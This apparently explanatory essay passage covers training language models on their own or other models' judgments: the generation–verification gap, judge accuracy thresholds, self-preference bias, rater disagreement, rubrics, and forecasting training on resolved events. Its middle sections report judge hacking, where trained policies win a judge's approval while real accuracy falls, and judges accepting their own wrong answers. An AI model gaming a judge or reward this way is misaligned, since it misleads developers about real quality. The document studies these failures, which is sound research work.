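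This rule fitted people's choices better than five alternatives, including one in which values stayed fixed and one in which they faded. But it also predicted a slight rise in accuracy that did not occur. In the clearest test of whether values drifted, participants rated each symbol before and after the covered phase, and their ratings of the more valuable symbols did not rise significantly relative to the others. The researchers suggest that the rating scale left too little room for change, or that forgetting hid the effect, and they caution that their data do not clearly separate confidence from other forms of self-reinforcement. *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* (Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues, 2020) provides separate evidence that values can change without feedback. Participants repeatedly chose between items they had learned to associate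 with rewards. Although they saw no outcomes, these choices changed the associations and biased later choices.

Larrick and Feiler cite research in which people without any feedback greatly overestimated their own performance, but became more modest when they expected prompt, accurate results.

### Why one group improved and the other did not

The women in the visual experiment had new evidence on every trial, because each patch tilted one way or the other and their confidence reflected how well they had seen it. The people choosing symbols got no new evidence once the cards were covered, so they could only repeat what they already believed, and they became surer of it. Together with the hiring arithmetic, this suggests that self-supplied feedback helps people whose first impressions are mostly right and who are surer when they are right, but otherwise tends to preserve their errors.

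The evidence for this rule is suggestive and comes from comparing different tasks. None of these experiments varied people's initial accuracy while keeping everything else the same. The confidence studies were small, and all the tasks had correct answers, unlike writing a condolence letter. The narrower finding that 64 people grew more confident without becoming more accurate has the best support. The researchers could detect this only because they knew what each symbol was worth.

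## Testing whether the model can recognise better work before training it

Before training a language model on its own judgments, a developer can test whether the model's initial judgments of its work are mostly right. The model writes several drafts and picks the best, then people or another trusted source judge whether it picked well. If its picks are no better than random, its judgments are not useful for training.

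### The gap between choosing and writing

Motwani and colleagues call the advantage of choosing over writing the generation–verification gap. Their definition starts from a function $Q(x, y)$, the true quality, from 0 to 1, of an output $y$ to a prompt $x$. A model's generative ability is the expected quality of a single draw:

$$\bar{G} = \mathbb{E}[Q(x, y)]$$

Its self-verification ability is the expected quality of the output it ranks highest among $N$ independent draws:

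$$\bar{V}^{(N)} = \mathbb{E}[Q(x, y_{i^*})]$$

Here $y_{i^*}$ is the top-ranked output. The model has a gap if $\bar{V}^{(N)}$ is greater than $\bar{G}$ for some $N$. For example, if single condolence letters average 0.50 and the letters the model picks from sets of four average 0.56, the gap at $N = 4$ is 0.06.

Motwani and colleagues looked for this gap in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open-weight models with four and eight billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote $N$ stories, compared every pair (28 comparisons for eight stories) and chose the story with the highest win rate. GPT-5.2, a stronger model from OpenAI, then judged the chosen story against five held-out stories for the same prompt. The chosen stories beat these single draws more than half the time from $N = 2$ onwards, and their win rate rose with $N$. Qwen3-8B had the larger gap at every $N$.

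With two drafts, the gap is the product of two factors:

$$\bar{V}^{(2)} - \bar{G} = \mu\,\nu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[|\Delta|], \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[|\Delta|\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\right]}{\mathbb{E}[|\Delta|]}$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the two drafts, and $q$ is the probability that the judge ranks the better one first. The factor $\mu$ is the average size of the difference. The factor $\nu$ measures how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two drafts differ by 0.20 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time whatever the difference, the gap is 0.20 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.04.

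The weighting matters because plain accuracy counts every pair equally. Suppose half the pairs differ by only 0.05 because of small grammar slips, and the judge is right on 90% of them. The other half differ by 0.35 because one letter is more tactful, and the judge is right on 40% of them. Its accuracy is 65%, but the gap is −0.0075, so the developer would do slightly better by picking letters at random.

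A gap near zero can mean that the drafts are too alike, in which case the developer can try sampling more varied ones. It can also mean that the drafts differ but the judge cannot tell which are better, and more drafts will not fix that. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised form of training, a small enough update raises expected quality in proportion to the gap. The proof covers only the next small step, because the gap changes as the model changes.

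The test's main weakness is that it used GPT-5.2's judgments as the measure of true quality. The results show only that the Qwen models' choices agreed with GPT-5.2's more often than chance would predict. If all these models overrate ornate prose, their choices will show a gap in quality even though readers notice no improvement. Adding more models to the panel helps less than it seems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites an estimate that nine leading judges make such similar mistakes that they are worth about two independent votes. A developer therefore needs readers' choices for at least a sample of the prompts.

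### When neither text has an obvious fault

A judge could also produce a gap by rejecting drafts with obvious faults, such as a plot that contradicts itself, even if it cannot identify which of two sound stories is more moving. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs from which such faults had been removed.

The WritingPreferenceBench benchmark covers 51 kinds of writing, from eulogies to film scripts. Twenty models wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt. Trained annotators scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better answer, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ greatly.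 This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

Fourteen language models given only an instruction to pick the better text were right 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven reward models, trained specifically to score answers, averaged 58.2%. Ying and colleagues note that reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, an older test in which many of the worse answers are unsafe, false or off-task. Judges that score well on such a test may mostly be detecting errors.

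One reward model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, did much better, scoring 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the model writing out its reasoning before it scores. But two related reward models that also reason first reached only 56.8% and 62.5% in English. Among the prompted judges, those built for reasoning did no better than the others. A fairly small model can therefore judge such pairs well, but it is unclear why this one did.

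Accuracy also varies widely between genres, which an average doesn't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of English poetry pairs but only 34.8% of English script pairs. Judging by the percentages, each of these genres has only about two dozen English pairs, so chance probably explains part of the difference. However, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on the English scripts, meaning they mostly preferred the scripts that people liked less. Asking a second model would therefore rarely have exposed the mistake.

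The benchmark's matching did not fully control for length, since preferred English answers varied about three times as much in length as rejected ones. The judges were models from 2025, and current ones may do better. A developer can check this with the same method, by screening out faulty drafts and asking readers to choose between the sound ones.

### How models treat their own answers

Many judges also favour their own text, a bias called self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this bias on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference, 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, was the largest among the eight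 models they tested.

Part of that difference may come from a reasonable expectation that GPT-4's answer is better, since people preferred it in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons. To separate bias from quality, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used only pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 tasks, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders. The paper measured bias as how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

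Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives a bias of +0.307. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.229, meaning it chose its own answers less often than the baseline. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias.

Models that were good at judging could still be biased for or against their own answers. Thirteen of the models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Asking four strongly biased models to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The measurements depend on two models' classifications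 of which answers were equal in quality, though three human experts agreed with 79.8% of those classifications in a set of deliberately difficult cases.

In self-generated preference training, both drafts usually come from the model itself, so a bias toward its own work doesn't favour either one, but a bias toward familiar text can. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open models they examined favoured texts with low perplexity, to which the judge itself assigns high probability. Several favoured such texts more strongly than people did, whether or not the model had written them. A judge with this bias would tend to choose the draft it was already more likely to write, and training on those choices would amount to sharpening.

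Models are also more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers as correct. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote them, and all six were more likely to accept their own. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. If a judge accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, these ratios imply that it accepts about 78% to 93% of its own.

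Even when the models could not see the proposed answer and answered the question again from scratch, 79.0% of the new answers matched the original error or were compatible with it. The experiment used questions with definite answers and did not test whether models are more lenient with their own wrong answers than with their own right ones. It does show that a second opinion from the same model is weak evidence, because whatever caused the first mistake is often still there.

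### How accurate a judge needs to be

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that seems to show how accurate a judge must be for training to help. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with group-relative policy optimization, using several judges in turn. They measured each judge's accuracy on 2,000 answers, half of them correct. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than it was before training, while judges at 92% or more improved it.

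The judges on either side of the line between harm and benefit were Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 81.1%, and Qwen3-4B, which scored 92.0%. Yan and colleagues did not train with any judge in between, so the experiment does not show at what score harm turns into benefit. The judges could also see the correct answer to each problem and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. Without the correct answer, which would not exist for an open-ended task, the same two judges scored 62.1% and 74.4%.

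Other evidence suggests that accuracy alone does not determine the result. For a judge that accepts or rejects single answers, Gupta and Joshi summarise the strength of the training signal as:

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

Here $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, the policy should in theory still improve whenever $J$ is positive, but more slowly. When half the answers are correct, $J$ equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so a judge at 81.1% has a $J$ of 0.62. Such a judge should only have slowed the policy's improvement, but the policy got worse. One likely explanation is that many of the judge's errors were in the same direction, though it may also have been less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark.

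Experiments that deliberately add random errors to the rewards fit this explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But random errors are not always safe, since a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

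Even training with a strong judge may not improve a model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes policies trained on judges' verdicts and tested on 200 held-out problems with known answers. Accuracy stayed flat with the strongest judge and fell with weaker ones, in the worst case from about 33% to 2%. Meanwhile, the judges accepted a growing share of the answers, with one judge's acceptance rate rising from 57% to 91%. In two of the runs, randomly sampled answers did improve, but only because the policy more often gave the answers that were already its most likely ones.

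### A check with 1,000 pairs

A developer needs a test that separates random errors from shared ones, because the kind of error matters as well as the number. Suppose the model writes 1,000 pairs of condolence letters, and bereaved readers choose the better letter in each pair. The judge then compares each pair ten times, five with the letters in one order and five with the order reversed, and the majority verdict in each order counts. Three-to-two votes reveal random error, and taking the majority removes some of it. At Lambert's prices, the judge's 10,000 verdicts cost less than $100, while the readers' choices cost from about $1,000 to more than $10,000.

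Say that the judge agrees with the readers 70% of the time, averaged over the two orders, and that its verdict changes with the order on 240 pairs. On each of those pairs it is right once and wrong once. The remaining 760 verdicts hold in both orders, and the developer sorts them by whether the readers' choice was the longer letter or the shorter one:

| Pairs | Number | Judge right | Judge wrong |
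|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order | 240 | 120 on average | 120 on average |
| Stable verdict, better letter is longer | 380 | 350 | 30 |
| Stable verdict, better letter is shorter | 380 | 230 | 150 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

Discarding the 240 unstable pairs raises accuracy from 70% to 76% and removes any habit of choosing whichever letter comes first. But 180 stable errors remain, and in 150 of them the judge chose the longer letter. The judge is right on 92% of the pairs where readers chose the longer letter, but on only 61% of those where they chose the shorter. With 380 pairs in each group, chance would rarely move either figure by more than five points, so it is far too small to explain a 31-point gap.

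Among the stable pairs, readers chose the longer letter exactly half the time, while the judge chose it in 500 of 760 (66%). Training on these verdicts would push the model towards longer letters. Asking the judge more times would not help, because it gives the same wrong verdict each time.

Longer letters may also differ in other ways, such as containing more advice. To isolate the effect of length, the developer can add a paragraph of stock sympathy to the letter that readers liked less and run the judge again. If many verdicts switch to the padded letter, the judge is rewarding length. To test the effect of authorship, the developer can replace one letter in each pair with one from another model or a person that readers rate as equally good, then compare the results with a baseline, as Yang and colleagues did. The developer can also check whether the wrong verdicts tend to favour the letter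 to which the model assigns higher probability, which would point to sharpening.

In the other 30 stable errors the judge chose the shorter letter, so a preference for longer letters cannot explain them. They may have no common cause, or they may share one that the developer has not thought of, such as a preference for religious phrases. Reading them is the quickest way to find out.

A good result applies only to the kind of letters the judge has seen. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot. If training makes the letters more polished, the judge's accuracy may fall similarly, so the developer should keep some budget for asking readers again.

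## Tasks on which informed people disagree

Many bereaved readers would disagree about which letter is better, and the check with 1,000 pairs did not account for this. Some want a few plain lines and others want a full page, so a judge that picks the short letter will be wrong for some of them. A developer can deal with low judge accuracy by finding a better judge, but even a better judge cannot match both preferences when it has to pick one letter.

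### Why readers disagree

Suppose that 60 of 100 readers choose letter A and 40 choose letter B. The same split can come about in three ways.

The readers may be careless. Each would prefer A on a careful reading, but some skim or misread a line, so any one reader has only a 60% chance of picking A. These mistakes are independent, so they average out. A majority of 25 such readers picks A about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time.

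The question may also be underspecified. If the prompt doesn't say whether the letter comes from a close friend or the department head, some readers will imagine a friend and choose A, while others will imagine the department head and choose B. Asking more readers only measures more precisely how many made each assumption, so the developer has to rewrite the question.

Or the readers may understand the request in the same way but want different things. Even ten thousand of them will still split about 60 to 40, and the letter the majority prefers will be wrong for the other 40%.

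A developer can tell carelessness from settled taste by asking the same people again. Careless readers who pick one answer 60% of the time and the other 40% would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while readers with a settled taste would nearly always repeat it. If the split disappears once the prompt names the sender, the question was underspecified.

More specific questions seem to increase agreement among evaluators. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions that executives face, the correlation between different evaluators' scores was 0.29 with a general rubric and 0.52 with a checklist. Some of that gain may come from asking easier questions, since two people can agree that a plan mentions a budget and still disagree about whether the plan is good.

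Averaging also fails when careless raters share a habit. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people rated the reasons that forecasters gave for their predictions. The raters agreed weakly, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of an explanation's word count, but only 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy. Word count was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

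### How far experts agree with each other and with themselves

Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, distinguishes reliability (how closely a judge's repeated verdicts on the same wine match) from consensus (how closely different judges' verdicts match). Shanteau, whose work on professions with and without expertise came up earlier, collected both figures for several fields. The last column below shows consensus divided by reliability, a standard estimate of how much the experts would agree if each were perfectly consistent.

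| Profession | Agreement with other experts | Agreement with own earlier verdict | Estimated agreement without inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Livestock judges | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Clinical psychologists | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Stockbrokers | 0.32 | below 0.40 | above 0.80 |

Livestock judges and clinical psychologists disagree with their colleagues to a similar extent, but for different reasons. A psychologist's repeated judgments of the same case hardly agree, so most of the disagreement between psychologists is random, and averaging each one's judgments would remove it. A livestock judge gives nearly the same verdict each time, but other judges consistently give a different one, so averaging each judge's verdicts would not bring them together. The data come from separate studies with different cases, so small differences between professions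 mean little, but the contrast between these two is large.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) similarly distinguishes experts who weigh the cues differently from experts who apply their weights unreliably. It cites correlations between experts of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. The average correlation was 0.60 in a study where experts estimated how many advertising pages a magazine would sell.

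These correlations limit how closely a single standard can match individual experts. If the verdicts of any two experts in a large group have a correlation of $\rho$, the group's average verdict has a correlation of about $\sqrt{\rho}$ with a typical member's. For weather forecasters, this correlation with the average is 0.97, so it makes little difference whose preferences a model learns. For livestock judges it is 0.71, so a model that reproduced the average verdict perfectly would still often disagree with individual judges.

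High agreement does not prove that the experts are right, however, since doctors once agreed on bloodletting.

### Seeing the same qualities and weighing them differently

Models that judge text also disagree with each other. In *JudgeProfile* (September 2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues examined why by separating a verdict into perception and prioritization. Perception is which of two responses a model judges to have more of a quality, such as clarity or detail, and prioritization is how much each quality counts towards its choice. They gave 50,013 pairs of responses to 21 models. Each model chose the better response overall and, in separate requests, compared the two on 87 attributes.

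The models often agreed on how the two options in a pair compared on individual attributes but disagreed on which was better overall. Among the 19 models left after excluding two that leaned heavily towards one position, agreement on attribute comparisons was 91.9% when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different ones. On one pair of home workout plans, 11 models preferred one plan and eight the other. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer rated the first more insightful. Seven people who judged 21 disputed pairs showed the same pattern, agreeing on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attributes, though the set was small and hand-picked.

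To estimate priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's choices, much as lens model researchers do for people:

$$\Pr(\text{first response wins}) \approx \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \ldots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Each $d$ records which response has more of an attribute, each $w$ is the weight of that attribute, and $b$ is a constant. When the team fitted the formula to each half of a model's choices, the two sets of weights matched closely, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. The weights of different models were less similar, with an average correlation of 0.61. Like livestock judges, each model has stable priorities that differ from the others'. For instance, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

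Differences in taste do not explain all the disagreement between models. The 85.9% includes only comparisons where each model gave the same answer in both orders, which leaves out the least certain ones. It also averages over easy and hard attributes. When models chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. When two models disagree about factual accuracy, at least one is probably mistaken, and calling the dispute subjective would hide an error that the developer could fix.

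The datasets that developers use as a standard also conflict. Wordier responses tended to win in Nectar, which was labelled by AI, and to lose in PPE Best-of-K. A judge that closely matched one dataset would look biased on the other.

### What a better rubric can settle

Written criteria can improve a model's judgment, but a poor list can make it worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a rubric for each prompt without seeing any responses. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, fell from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. Its accuracy rose to 66.8% when it saw sample responses while writing the rubric.

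The team then refined the rubrics. If more than two of eight sample responses satisfied a criterion, a model split that criterion into narrower ones. The procedure discarded criteria that favoured a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's, removed near-duplicates, and adjusted the weights so that overlapping criteria did not count twice. Accuracy on JudgeBench reached 73.3%, but the benchmark consists of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, so that gain is little evidence of better judgment on matters of taste. On a set of ordinary people's preferences between chatbot answers, accuracy rose less, from 67.1% to 73.7%.

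The theory behind the method assumes that each pair has one true winner and that every useful criterion favours it more often than not. The criterion "keeps the letter short" meets that assumption if all readers like short letters. If half like short letters and half like long ones, the criterion favours the right letter for only half the readers, and on average it appears uninformative. A rubric refined against pooled preferences could then omit length even though every reader cares about it.

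A rubric also does not settle how much each criterion counts. When Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B a rubric of the six most important attributes, its accuracy rose by three points, but its priorities moved slightly further from those of the people and benchmarks it was supposed to match.

### How one set of priorities becomes the standard

Bereaved readers might fall into two equally large groups that both like personal detail, but one prefers short letters and the other prefers long ones. The first group gives a letter one point for detail and subtracts one for length. The second gives half a point for detail and one for length. Draft A is the short letter with a sentence about the garden, draft B is the page of general remarks, and a new draft, E, is a full page that mentions the garden.

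| Draft | Readers who want brevity | Readers who want length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, with detail | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B: long, without detail | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| E: long, with detail | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The average is useful to the extent that the groups agree. It ranks B last, and B is neither group's favourite. But it gives the same score to A and E, each of which is a different group's clear favourite.

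A judge model will rarely be so evenly balanced. If it gives length a weight of 0.1, E scores 0.85 and A scores 0.75. A pairwise verdict records only the winner, so a consistent judge with this slight preference for length picks E every time, exactly as a judge with a strong preference would.

Self-generated preference training then repeats that choice across thousands of prompts. Suppose the model at first writes letters like A and letters like E equally often, E earns a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, and each round starts from the previous round's model. Under the sharpening formula given earlier, with $\beta = 1$, the share of letters like E grows from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. At the start, a set of four drafts includes both kinds for seven prompts in eight. After three rounds, it includes both for fewer than one in five, so the judge mostly compares one long letter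 with another.

The share of readers who get the kind of letter they prefer falls from 50% to 5% among those who want brevity. Across both groups it stays at 50% throughout, so an average over all readers would show no harm.

Real runs are less regular than this calculation, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* provides evidence of the same narrowing. Two of its policies improved only by giving their most likely answers more often, which did no harm on problems with one right answer. On an open-ended task, the answers that disappear may be the ones some readers wanted.

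A model that stops writing clumsy letters also produces a narrower range of letters, so a fall in variety is not always a loss. To check whether it is, developers can sample several drafts per prompt before and after training, count how often each kind appears, and ask each group of readers separately whether the best draft has improved.

### Keeping the differences

Developers could respond to this worry by stating whose priorities apply. If half the training prompts say that the recipient likes brief notes and half say that the recipient would welcome a long letter, the judge can prefer a short letter in the first case and a long one in the second. These verdicts don't conflict because they are based on different stated preferences, and the model can learn to write both kinds of letter.

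The judge must follow the stated priorities, and a modest number of real choices can help it do so. Cao and colleagues kept each model's comparisons of individual attributes but fitted new weights for those attributes to the preferences recorded in each dataset. Average agreement with those preferences on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. Without one dataset that had unusually obvious differences in style, the gain was 4.0 points instead of 5.5. With 256 labelled pairs per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four models they compared. Fine-tuning did better on three of the four when it used all the data, perhaps because a fixed set of weights cannot express a preference that changes with the request.

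At Lambert's prices, 256 choices from each group of readers would cost about $256 to more than $2,560. For the letters, the developer would fit one set of weights to the choices of readers who want brevity and another to the choices of those who want length. Fitting a single set to everyone's choices would make A and E tie again.

Using several judges helps only if the developer keeps their verdicts separate. If one judge favours brevity and another favours length, averaging their scores gives the last column of the table, and adding a third judge lets whichever side has two votes win every time. If the developer instead uses direct preference optimization to train on both verdicts, A over E and E over A in equal numbers, the opposing preferences cancel, because the loss for that pair is lowest when the odds between A and E stay as they were in the reference model. Both judges prefer E to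 B, so training can still reduce the general remarks.

That preserves both kinds of letter, but it does not ensure that each reader gets the right one. Someone writing to a colleague they barely know may not be able to tell which kind would be welcome. The model could then offer a short draft and a long one and let the sender choose, if it can still write both after training.

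## Tasks whose outcomes arrive late

Later events settle some open-ended judgments. An election shows which forecast was closer, and a few years of experiments show whether a research plan deserved its funding. By then, developers have usually replaced the model that made the judgment, so they train on past outcomes or on early signs of future ones.

### What delay takes away

Skill requires enough opportunity to learn, as Kahneman and Klein argue. Delayed outcomes reduce that opportunity. A team that funds ten research projects every January and judges each one after three years will have 30 results after five years. Each result is also weak evidence of the team's judgment, because good bets often fail. Even across 80 events that each have a 70% chance of happening, the share that happens typically differs from 70% by about five percentage points through luck, which makes a 70% chance hard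 to tell from a 60% chance.

Delay also makes it hard to tell which choice produced the result. A three-year project may fail because of its central idea, its first experiment, a poor hire or bad luck. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, describe designing rewards for such long tasks as an unsolved problem. In scientific work, the sub-tasks depend on each other, and the right standard for judging them may become clear only after many experiments. A strategist also never learns how the rejected plan would have done.

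Forecasting avoids this last difficulty. A forecast rarely changes the event, so one outcome can score any number of forecasts, including those that nobody acted on. The outcome still does not show which step in the reasoning was right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that reasons badly has about an even chance of being right on a yes/no question, so training often reinforces bad reasoning.

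### Practising on questions that have already resolved

A language model's training text ends at some date, so the model can practice forecasting later events whose outcomes are already known. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*. They took 9,800 yes/no questions that had resolved between July and mid-December 2024 on Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. They used two open models with 14 billion parameters each, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the model read a summary of earlier news, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. It then tried again, up to four times, until it produced a different probability. This gave 9,427 questions with two forecasts, each with its own reasoning.

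The model wrote both forecasts in each pair, as in self-generated preference training, but the team ranked them by which was closer to the known real-world outcome. The team then trained on the ranked pairs with direct preference optimization.

They tested the models on 2,300 questions that resolved between 25 December 2024 and 23 January 2025, and scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. As a control, they trained each model on the same kind of pairs with the rankings randomized.

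| Model | Before training | Random rankings | Rankings from real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

The control matters because training also exposes a model to more news, which may be why Phi-4 improved a little even with random rankings. Training on rankings based on real outcomes lowered the score by about 7% compared with the control, and brought both models level with the much larger GPT-4o, at 0.196.

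### What one pair teaches

One question was whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would attend the presidential inauguration, and he did. Suppose one line of reasoning had ended at 60% and the other at 90%. Their Brier scores would be (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, so training on the pair would teach the model to reason more like the line that ended at 90%.

This may be the wrong lesson. If the news justified a probability of only 70%, then over many similar questions the 90% forecast would be closer seven times in ten, yet have the worse average score:

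| Forecast | Score if the event happens (70%) | Score if it does not (30%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

A ranking records which forecast was closer but not by how much, so it can reward overconfidence. The trained models show signs of this. The share of DeepSeek's forecasts that were nearly perfect (a score below 0.05) rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, but the share that were badly wrong (a score above 0.5) also rose, from 7.5% to 8.5%. The gains outweighed the losses on this test.

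Reinforcement learning can account for the size of the error by using the negative Brier score as the reward, but group-relative policy optimization removes this information when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of these two forecasts, the rewards differ by 0.15 if the event happens and by 0.45 if it does not. Division makes the two gaps equal, and the 90% forecast still scores better seven times in ten. Without division, 100 such questions push the model towards the 60% forecast with a total weight of 30 × 0.45 = 13.5, and towards the 90% forecast with only 70 × 0.15 = 10.5.

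Experiments in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) confirm that the division matters. A model trained with it put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, though the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The best system used ReMax, a related method that does not divide, and was trained on 10,000 market questions plus 100,000 generated by a language model. By combining seven forecasts per question, it scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. Polymarket's prices were still well ahead at 0.151.

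### More questions, more dates and the model's own research

Chandak and colleagues later tried to get more training data from the same history by generating about 52,000 questions from some 248,000 news articles. Most needed a short answer, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister, which is harder to guess than yes or no. When they rewarded only the Brier score, their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct but unlikely guess earned very little reward. Adding a reward for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4% and improved accuracy.

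Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on resolved events. Training improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The trained model also outperformed a Qwen model seven times its size.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence and forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. They scored all forecasts of an event against its outcome, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These questions often had more than two possible answers, so the scores are not comparable with those given earlier. Chance in an event's outcome affects all its forecasts, so the model learns less from these tasks than it would from 3,965 separate events.

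The same experiment shows how hard it is to assign credit over time. In one version, the model kept notes from one date to the next. A useful early note could improve a later forecast, but each step earned a reward only for its own forecast. Ye and colleagues left sharing credit across dates to future work.

Training can also change how a model researches. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25 while calibration improved by 30–40%. The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is tiny, and if these are Brier scores on yes/no questions, where lower is better, answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten both.

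### How answers leak into past questions

All of this depends on the model not knowing what happened. Leakage is when information from after the forecast date reaches the model, so that it can look up or recall the answer. Leakage makes a poor forecaster look good in testing, and in training it can teach a model to look for the answer in the prompt, which is useless for real forecasts.

The model's original training text is the most obvious place it could have already seen the outcomes. Ye and colleagues avoided this by using only events that happened after their model's weights were publicly released. A newer model may have read about those events, so a developer who switches to one has to collect new questions.

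Search results are harder to control. Chandak and colleagues cite work by Paleka and colleagues showing that a search engine's date filter can let later information through, since publishers update old articles and later events can influence the ranking of results. Both Chandak's and Ye's teams therefore searched a stored news archive instead of the live web, and Chandak's team also excluded articles from the last month before a question resolved. Turtel and colleagues used a search service in their reinforcement learning experiment, but had OpenAI's o3 look for news that should not yet have existed and dropped the affected test questions.

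A generated question may contain its own answer. Chandak and colleagues told the model that wrote their questions to avoid this, but more than 40% of the questions they selected still contained the answer. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting. Training helped after they rewrote or removed the questions that gave away the answer.

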